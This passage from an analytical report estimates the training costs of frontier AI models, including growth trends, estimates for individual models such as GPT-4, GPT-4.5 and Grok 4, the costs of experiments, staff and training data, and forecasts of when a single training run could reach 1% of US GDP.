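| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 0.47 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Acquisition of the cluster | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.40 |

The intervals come from the revised paper. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the first version, and reports 45 models and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for the main trend. Both sets of numbers are in circulation.

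At 2.4 times a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM), costs double about every nine months. This is almost twice the 0.2 OOM a year that Cottier found in 2023 for the largest systems, but below his 0.49 for systems of all sizes. The rental method gives nearly the same growth rate as the amortised method, although its individual estimates are about twice as high. This agreement makes errors in the prices less of a concern, but both methods use the same chip-hours, so any error in those would affect both.

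The TPU estimates affect the growth rate more. Excluding them raises it from 2.4 to about 3 times a year, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, according to the paper's statistical test. Over five years, costs would multiply by 80 at the lower rate and by about 240 at the higher one.

Some of the difference probably comes from DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which also distorted the 2023 trend. In its current cost table, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in October 2017, and no later model in the table costs as much until December 2019. Excluding the TPU models removes this expensive early case and recent Google models that look cheap, such as Gemini Ultra, and both removals make the line steeper. The higher rate may therefore be accurate for buyers of NVIDIA chips but not for the frontier as a whole.

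The main result holds whether the frontier is defined as the top 3, 5 or 20 models. It falls if models are instead chosen by their distance from the general compute trend, a rule that leaves out many early models.

Training runs became about 1.2 times longer each year, so each run used up more of its cluster's value. If amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year, the cost of acquiring the clusters should therefore have grown only about 2 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found that it grew 2.5 times a year, and they attribute the difference to the slightly different sets of models in the two calculations.

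### Error bands and two models with known costs

The team estimated the possible error in a single cost by random sampling, as Cottier had in 2023. They assumed, for example, that chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three and that the server factor was between 1.3 and 2.1. The table gives the resulting 90% intervals as multiples of the estimate.

| Estimate | Models trained on NVIDIA chips | Models trained on TPUs |
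|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Amortised hardware and electricity | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

Under the 2024 cost model, GPT-4's amortised training cost was between $12 million and $160 million, and its cluster price was between $400 million and $1.6 billion. The cluster price is more certain because it does not depend on depreciation or the length of the training run.

Cottier and colleagues could test the method on only two models for which both the hardware use and a cost were public. One is BLOOM, an open multilingual model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. Its largest version, with 176 billion parameters, took about 1.16 million A100-hours to train. The project had a €3 million grant, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. If spending was proportional to energy use, the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised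 estimate is $0.8 million to $0.9 million, and the rental estimate is $2.0 million.

The BLOOM team also described the project as equivalent to $2–5 million of cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. A 37% share of that is $0.7–1.9 million, a range too wide to strongly favour either method.

The other model is Meta's OPT-175B. The developers' logbook records a cluster cost of $2,500 an hour, and training lasted 793.5 hours, for a total of $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million is 25% below this, and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million is 65% below. The hourly figure was approximate, and if it was based on rental prices, it is a fairer test of the rental method than of the amortised one.

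The reported cost is higher than the amortised estimate by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 for BLOOM and 2.8 for OPT-175B. Both gaps are within the error band, but the method omits building, maintenance and idle time, which would make its estimates too low. Both models trained on NVIDIA chips for a publicly known length of time, so these comparisons do not test the TPU prices or the secondhand figures for GPT-4's hardware.

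## Cost estimates for individual models, 2021 to 2025

The developers of BLOOM and OPT-175B disclosed both the hardware they used and a cost. For most frontier models, outsiders have had to infer the hardware, the cost, or both, and estimates for the same model can differ by more than a factor of seven.

The table below lists the main estimates for the final training run. Most of the rental figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*. Stanford HAI now adjusts them for inflation, which is probably why its figure for GPT-4 rose from $78 million to $79 million.

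| Model and release date | Estimate | Method | Source | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | $3.0 million | Price of the actual chip | Cottier for Epoch AI | $1.2 million to $30 million |
| | $6 million | Cloud rental | Stanford HAI | None published |
| PaLM, April 2022 | $3.2 million | Trend in chip prices | Cottier for Epoch AI | About $2.6 million to $64 million |
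| | $12 million | Cloud rental | Stanford HAI | None published |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | Amortised | Cottier and colleagues | $12 million to $160 million |
| | $79 million | Cloud rental | Stanford HAI | None published |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | $30 million | Amortised | Cottier and colleagues | $6 million to $150 million |
| | $192 million | Cloud rental | Stanford HAI | None published |
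| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | $170 million | Cloud rental | Stanford HAI | None published |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | $390 million | Cloud rental | Midpoint of ranges from Epoch AI | About $200 million to $750 million |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $490 million | Cloud rental and amortised | Epoch AI | None published; perhaps $100 million to $1 billion |

The ranges for the two oldest models follow Cottier's view that true costs were probably twice his actual-chip estimates, but could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 times as high. For Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, doubling his figure gives exactly the rental estimate. The rental figures have no published ranges, but they are no more certain than the others, because Cottier and colleagues allow for a factor-of-three error in chip-hours, which would affect a rental estimate as much as an amortised one.

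### PaLM: $3.2 million or $23 million

In a report for Epoch AI, Cottier estimated that training PaLM cost $3.2 million. He had no price for the TPUs Google used, so he relied on the general trend in speed per dollar. He compared his result with three outside estimates, all based on rental prices. The lowest, $9.2 million, assumes NVIDIA A100s at Lambda's rental prices instead of TPUs. The second, $17 million, multiplies chip-hours by a rental price for TPUs, and the third, $23.1 million, is calculated from training compute.

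Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, quotes the PaLM paper as reporting that training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, or 8.4 million chip-hours. That total is not in dispute. The $17 million estimate comes to about $2 per chip-hour, and Cottier's to $0.38.

Utilisation explains little of this gap. Cottier assumed 35%, while SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* gives 46.2% for PaLM. But the 8.4 million hours include downtime and repeated steps. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a TPU v4 has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second, so average utilisation over the whole period was about 30%, which is close to Cottier's assumption.

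The main disagreement is about price. Cottier thought the outside estimates were at least twice the true cost because they used on-demand prices. In August 2022, Google Cloud offered 37% off its TPU v4 price for a one-year commitment and 55% off for three years, and presumably still made a profit. Taking 55% off the highest estimate leaves $10.4 million, more than three times Cottier's figure. He concluded that his own estimates were probably too low. His corrections raise a trend-line estimate about fourfold, so his best guess for PaLM would have been around $13 million.

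Under the 2024 cost model, this correction seems too large for Google. The model's estimate for a TPU v4 is about $5,200 before servers and networking. If the chips were half a year old when training began, the run used up about $2.7 million of their value, not counting electricity. This is close to Cottier's original $3.2 million, though partly by luck, since his trend line is for GPUs and the TPU cost is very uncertain. The run probably cost Google a few million dollars in hardware value, while an outside customer would have paid $12 million or more.

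### GPT-4 and Altman's $100 million

The rental estimate for GPT-4 is about twice the amortised one because it uses a higher price per chip-hour. Both are lower than the figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI.

Altman may have been counting more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used up $90 million of hardware value over GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, evaluation and fine-tuning but not staff. They assume that development takes about 2.2 times as much compute as the final run. Renting the same compute would have cost about $170 million. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's machines, so its actual bill may have been closer to the rental figure than to the $90 million.

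The outside estimates could also be too low. The uncertainty range for the amortised cost goes up to $160 million, so the final run alone could have cost more than $100 million. Altman's statement is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two methods.

### Gemini Ultra and Google's own chips

The rental estimate for Gemini Ultra is more than six times the amortised one, whereas for GPT-4 it is only twice as high. The ratio is larger for Gemini Ultra mainly because TPUs cost Google so little. According to the figures Cottier and colleagues use, an equally fast NVIDIA chip would have cost 2.3 times as much. If Google had paid that price, the amortised estimate would rise from $30 million to about $67 million, and the rental estimate would be less than three times that amount.

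The age of the chips accounts for some of the remaining difference. Google's TPUs had lost more of their value before the training run than the A100s used for GPT-4 had, which lowers the amortised cost estimate, but rental prices do not necessarily fall as quickly as the value of the chips.

The estimated TPU cost may be too low because it only partly accounts for what Google spent on designing several generations of chips. Google also loses income when it uses TPUs that customers would have rented, which could justify a higher figure. But it probably could not have rented out tens of thousands of extra chips for about 100 days without cutting its prices. The $192 million is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the income Google gave up than as a record of its spending.

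### Llama 3.1 405B and the price of an H100-hour

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, was one of the few 2024 models whose training cost Epoch AI could estimate. The estimate, $170 million, seems to be based on a high rental price for chips. Stanford HAI reports that training drew 25.3 million watts and took about 90 days. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, is rated at about 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts, which suggests that training used 15,000 to 18,000 chips for a total of 32 million to 39 million chip-hours. At $170 million, that is $4.40 to $5.30 per chip-hour.

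At $2 an hour, the rate in the Olmo 3 estimate, the same run would cost about $64 million to $78 million. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, a news report on Epoch AI's work, gives some support for a lower figure. It says Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Llama 3, which would put Llama 3 at about $54 million. The report does not specify which Llama 3 model was compared, but if it was the 405-billion-parameter version, the published estimates for that model differ by a factor of three.

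### Working out a cost for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its compute in FLOP, so it estimated the cost from chip-hours. It gave a range for each input, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 | Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
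| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 | A run that probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | General rental prices of about $2 |

The geometric midpoint, or geometric mean of the low and high values, suits quantities that could be wrong by a multiple in either direction. The midpoints give

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours

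185 million chip-hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The estimate ranges from $130 million with all three low values to $1.19 billion with all three high values. Both extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to be far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about $200 million to $750 million. The number of chips affects the estimate most. With the other inputs at their midpoints, 40,000 chips gives about $250 million and 100,000 gives $620 million.

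A rental price is more appropriate for OpenAI than for Google or Meta, because OpenAI owned few chips in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. It may still have paid Microsoft a different rate from the market price.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million for this model's pre-training as an illustration, but adds in a note that the cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's, which it rounds to $500 million. The midpoint of $390 million is closer to the figure in the note than to the illustrative one.

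### Grok 4, the largest known training run

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Epoch AI based its cost estimate on what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has more than 200,000 chips, according to Mezha, so it could have supplied those hours in about 51 days.

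Grok 4's training cost is harder to estimate than that of earlier models because of its reinforcement learning. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which no developer had done before. Outsiders cannot easily calculate the reinforcement learning compute from the model's size and training data, because they do not know how much text the model generated during training.

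Epoch AI then estimated the run's cost in two ways, both of which came to about $490 million. The first used rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The second added the run's share of the chips' purchase price, based on how quickly the chips lose their value, to the cost of 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. The electricity cost about $39 million at the middle of Epoch AI's range of electricity prices.

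Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement makes the hourly price more credible but not the chip-hours. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of chip-hours and compute rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Those two estimates are also slightly hard to reconcile. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have had to run at about 57% of the peak speed used elsewhere in these estimates. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%, and reinforcement learning tends to lower utilisation. xAI may have used a faster number format for some of the work, or the compute estimate may be too high. If neither is true and utilisation was 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million.

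Other estimates of the compute vary more widely. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, says that some people think xAI may have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It calls this claim dubious and says that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. At Epoch AI's cost of about one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, these runs would cost $1 billion and $100 million. Grok 4 probably cost more than GPT-4, but it is much less certain that it cost more than GPT-4.5.

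### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although the exact amounts are unknown.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million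 of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test used to measure performance.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time and computing capacity to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to give a smaller model enough post-training to match GPT-4.5's total compute. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good tasks for the model to practise on. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a larger one.

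In an article for *Transformer*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would take at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months while it also needed them for experiments and for answering users.

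The most capable new model can have a much cheaper final training run than an older one. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of that size would cost about $60 million or less. Grok 4 had a larger training run but, according to Transformer, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

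Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so its cheaper final run does not mean it was cheaper to develop. Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing quickly enough to soon make up a large share of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What is known about models released in 2026

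Public evidence on newer models is mostly limited to rough estimates of compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that recent frontier training runs used around 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of that size would cost about $100 million, or less on newer chips that do more computation per dollar.

The record cost of a single training run does not seem to have risen much either. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive model in Epoch AI's database, using amortised costs in 2023 dollars. In July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million. That is close to Grok 4's cost adjusted for inflation, so the database probably contained no newer model that was much more expensive. But the database includes costs for only some models, and a developer could have completed a larger run without releasing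 enough information for outsiders to estimate its cost.

Developers now disclose less of the information used to make these estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had open-source code.

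Outsiders can sometimes still estimate compute from other evidence, such as the size of a data centre or a model's scores on standard tests. A company's total costs are easier to find than the cost of an individual model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but does not show how much of that went into the final training run of any one model.

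## Costs outside the final training run: experiments, staff and data

Most of the estimates for individual models leave out experiments, staff and data. Cottier and colleagues estimated the computing and staff costs of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They covered only these four because the method takes longer than pricing a final run and needs a list of each model's contributors.

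| Part of development cost | Share if staff pay includes equity | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29 to 49% | 19 to 33% |
| Computing hardware | 47 to 64% | 61 to 76% |
| Electricity | 2 to 6% | 2 to 7% |

Equity means the company shares employees receive as part of their pay. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the four models.

If hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost of developing GPT-4, the $90 million of hardware value used up implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million, or three and a half to five times the estimate for the final training run. The $90 million depends on an assumption about how much computing the experiments took, and the remaining $50 million to $100 million depends mostly on guesses about staff costs.

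### How much computing the experiments take

Developers rarely report their experiments, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess the ratio of the computing used in a model's whole development to that used in its final training run. They estimated a 90% chance that this ratio was between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

The estimate of this factor, total development compute divided by compute for the final training run, drew on four pieces of evidence. OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 14% of the compute for the full-size model. That makes the factor at least 1.14, and almost certainly higher, because the count leaves out failed runs and all other experiments. For BLOOM, about 63% of the compute went into smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7. The OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. A published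 estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure has one unit of experimentation for every two of training, which implies a factor of 1.5. "Training" in that estimate includes some tuning and retraining, so the true factor was probably higher.

Cottier and colleagues considered the Meta, BLOOM and OPT-175B cases more typical than GPT-3 and settled on a factor close to 2. They had no measured case near the upper limit of 4, which they chose because a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

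All of this evidence comes from models released by 2022, and later projects have higher factors. The chip-hours for Olmo 3 imply a factor of 5.6, not counting the artificial training text. Morrison and colleagues had found a factor of only about 2 for their earlier models, and they attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A developer that only pre-trains a model has one main round of experiments, while the Olmo team had to develop at least six stages. Experiments took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pre-training, 91 to 93% for reinforcement learning and 97.5% for the stage that trains on selected data, where the team tried many mixtures before one short final run.

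The most detailed records come from Kyutai, a French research lab that spent nine months developing Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs of 3,534 training runs. The logs cover everything except Moshi's underlying text model, for which Kyutai supplied only totals. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and tests for the research paper and the safety analysis another 11%.

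| Project | Total compute as a multiple of the final runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, counting only its smaller versions | At least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | About 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | About 2 |
| BLOOM | About 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 |
| Moshi's text model | About 6.5 |
| Moshi's main speech model | About 40 |

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference between Moshi's two models to novelty. The text model follows a fairly standard design, while the speech model was arguably the first of its kind, so Kyutai had to try many designs that it later dropped. The factor of 40 is therefore a poor guide to the next version of an established chatbot. Olmo 3 and Moshi's text model are closer matches, but both are far smaller than frontier models, whose developers can test ideas on small models before an enormous final run. A factor of 2.2 seems reasonable for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in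 2022. It is probably too low for the reasoning models of 2025, whose developers also had to experiment with reinforcement learning.

### Guessing headcounts and pay

To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of full-time workers by their yearly pay and by the length of the project, from the first experiments to publication. They counted researchers, engineers and managers, but left out operations and data-centre staff.

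The team began its headcount with the contributors named in each model's paper. Many of them had worked on the model only part-time, and nobody outside the company knew how much. For every model except Gemini Ultra, the team therefore assumed that each contributor did between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. For GPT-4, which has 284 listed contributors, this gives the equivalent of about 57 full-time workers at the median, with a range of 14 to 227.

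The team estimated pay by averaging data from two websites that collect salaries. One set covered Google software engineers from junior to very senior levels, and the other covered AI staff at many companies. Base salary ranged from $140,000 to $160,000 a year, and the team added 25 to 40% for taxes and benefits. Equity ranged from $35,000 to $490,000. Total pay ranged from $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. At the median, 57 full-time workers would cost about $19 million a year.

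Cottier and colleagues warn that these pay figures may be especially unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when its shares were hard to value.

Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%. The researchers who made the estimate suspect this is unusual, partly because Google's cheap chips keep the hardware cost low. The Gemini paper also names 941 people. The researchers assumed that the 428 listed only as "Contributors" each spent about 1% of their time on the model, and thought even this might be too much.

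Company accounts allow a rough check on staff's share of costs. Epoch AI took spending figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published before selling shares in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on computing for research and development (R&D). In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D computing. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of the two costs combined, even counting employees who do no research.

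This is slightly below the 29 to 49% for the four models, but the two companies mostly rent their computing, and rental prices are about twice amortised costs. If the hardware and electricity for the four models had cost twice as much, staff would have made up 17 to 32% of the total. The accounts fit that range well, although they come from much smaller companies in a country where pay may differ.

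### Final runs as a share of research spending

The same kind of accounts can show how much of a company's R&D computing goes into final runs. Epoch AI first worked this out for OpenAI in 2024, and Denain and Wu then did it for MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer pays for a model's computing some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting three months later.

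| Company | Spending period | Models released | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI depends on an assumption about how the company spread its research costs. Press reports based on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but said OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and charged half of it to that year. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about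 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%, still a small part of the spending. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of that year are projections.

Leaked accounts support the general size of the estimate. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited documents that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024. Subtracting Epoch AI's $5 billion for computing leaves $2.8 billion for staff and all other R&D. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. The *Financial Times* verified the documents, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites the newspaper for the same $34 billion in total spending.

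The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's share, and Epoch AI's compute estimates for the other models span very wide ranges. For Sora Turbo, which generates video, the high estimate is 100 times the low one. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted compute into dollars at assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They assumed utilisation of only 15 to 35% for pre-training, because the H800 chip has slower memory and slower links to other chips than the H100.

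MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the final runs of the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo research from the total.

The spending totals for MiniMax also conflict. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for just the last nine. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D computing in late 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and spending was steady, the yearly total would be about $189 million and the share for final runs about 17%. Z.ai's share may be too high for another reason: its filing counts fees paid to outside computing providers but does not separate out the cost of its own research hardware.

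### One model or a whole research programme

A 9.6% share means that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D computing as on final runs. The equivalent ratios are 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai. These ratios cover more spending than Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2, which includes only the work that led to one model. A company's R&D total also includes basic research, models that it never releases and early work on models that will come out years later.

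Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model's final training run and $120 million on experiments for that model. Developing the model then costs $220 million, or 2.2 times the cost of the final run. In the same year, the developer spends $250 million on early experiments for the next model and $80 million on unsuccessful research, which brings its total spending to $550 million. The final run is 18% of that total. Dividing the year's spending by the cost of the run would give a factor of 5.5, which overstates the cost of developing the model.

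Fast growth widens the gap, because some of this year's experiments are for a larger model than the one the company is about to release. Epoch AI reported a projection that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic has grown even faster. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $433 million for 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of 2026 alone. Anthropic's totals also include the cost of answering users, so they cannot be used to calculate the share spent on final training runs.

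Multiplying the cost of GPT-4.5's final run by ten would therefore overstate its development cost. The result, about $4 billion, is four fifths of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024, when the company was also developing GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. The company-wide figure is more useful for estimating the cost of producing leading models year after year.

Morrison and colleagues point out that experiments took 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, within the 77 to 90% that Denain and Wu's shares imply for the three companies. They treat this as independent support for their result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Olmo count covers one project, while the company totals cover all work, including unreleased and future work that raises their percentages.

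Final training runs make up a larger share of a company's total FLOP than of its spending, because a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. Researchers leave chips idle between experiments and lose time to failed jobs, while engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy.

### What it would cost to pay for the training text

Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data. Some publishers and social media companies, including Reddit, have sold AI developers the right to use their text, but most people who wrote the training data have received nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers should pay these writers, and that fair pay would exceed all the other costs of producing a model combined.

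They estimated the cost of hiring people to write each dataset from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time for thought, research or editing. They also assumed a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed and wage, writing costs about $2.14 per thousand words.

Olmo 3 32B's initial training used 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.1 trillion words. Writing them would take about 2.3 billion hours and, at the price above, cost $8.8 billion, about 3,200 times the developers' $2.75 million estimate for training the model.

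Kandpal and Raffel made the same comparison for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. In every case, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Most of their training cost figures cover only hardware and electricity, but adding experiments and staff does not change the conclusion. If the GPT-4 ratio is based on the $40 million estimate, the model's text would cost about $12 billion, more than 60 times the highest estimate above of its full development cost.

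The assumed price is almost certainly too low for good writing. At that price, the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but the publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition, not counting printing. Developers who had to pay for text would use less of it, though. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Buying a quarter as much text for GPT-4 would still cost $3 billion.

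The main objection is that developers do not owe this money, however much labour went into the text. On this view, a model learns from text much as a person does. Kandpal and Raffel compare it to a software engineer who reads a blog post, uses it to speed up the company's product and gets a raise. Few people would think the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. The legal version of this argument is that training is "fair use" under US copyright law because it turns the text into something new. Several lawsuits over this question were under way when the paper came out.

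Their estimate doesn't resolve this objection because it measures how much work went into the text, not whether developers owe anything for using it. It also assigns each model the full cost of its dataset. Many developers train on the same web pages, so if each paid the full amount, the writers would be paid many times over for the same work. Splitting the cost would leave each developer with much less to pay, though for the largest datasets that amount could still exceed the cost of training.

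Another objection is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Kandpal and Raffel's own figures support this. They compared the cost of a recent dataset with annual revenue at ten organisations. The dataset cost more than 10% of annual revenue at eight of them, and more than the entire year's revenue at three. They suggest that developers could instead pay authors a share of what a model earns, which would spread the cost over time and avoid a large bill before the model has any customers.

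## Forecasts made from the cost trend, and how they turned out

In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier used his cost estimates to forecast when a single training run would cost 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion at the 2021 level. Like the other forecasts below, this one covers the final training run but not experiments, staff or data. He took the 1% threshold from Ajeya Cotra, who assumed in her 2020 model that no one would spend more than that on one run. The $233 billion is slightly less than the 2021 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

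### Cottier's trend and his best guess

The year in which costs reach the ceiling depends on the starting cost and the growth rate:

year = starting year + (log₁₀ of ceiling − log₁₀ of starting cost) ÷ growth in OOM a year

Cottier started from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further and released in June 2022. At an estimated $3.27 million, it was the most expensive system in his data. With his growth rate for all systems, the calculation is

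2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032.

With the 0.2 OOM a year he found for the largest systems, the answer is 2047. For the start of 2025, the faster trend gives

$3.27 million × 10^(2.5 × 0.5) ≈ $58 million,

which Cottier rounded to $60 million.

He did not expect this. His best guess for the start of 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Most of the increase from the trend line's $58 million comes from his view that trend-line estimates like Minerva's were about four times too low. Correcting for that alone would raise the figure to about $230 million. The rest may come from his use of a random simulation, because the average of such a simulation can be well above its midpoint.

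For growth after 2025, he began with a mixture of his two historical rates, 0.39 OOM a year. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion by about 2035. He thought this had more than a 10% chance of happening but less than a 50% chance, so he cut the rate to 0.3. He then cut it to 0.2 out of deference to Cotra, who expected spending to slow down. The result is

2025 + (11.37 − 8.58) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2039.

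Cottier's published date is 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. He suspected that the simulation had added the extra year.

The growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is an average over the whole period until someone builds an AI system that transforms the economy. Cottier expected growth to exceed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for a period of two to five years, once AI was clearly having a major economic effect.

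### Other forecasts

Cotra had assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She expected spending to grow quickly until then and afterwards to slow to a doubling every two years, because even rich developers would find it harder to raise money for runs above $1 billion. She wrote that this would bring the cost to $100 billion by 2040, though doubling exactly every two years gives about $180 billion.

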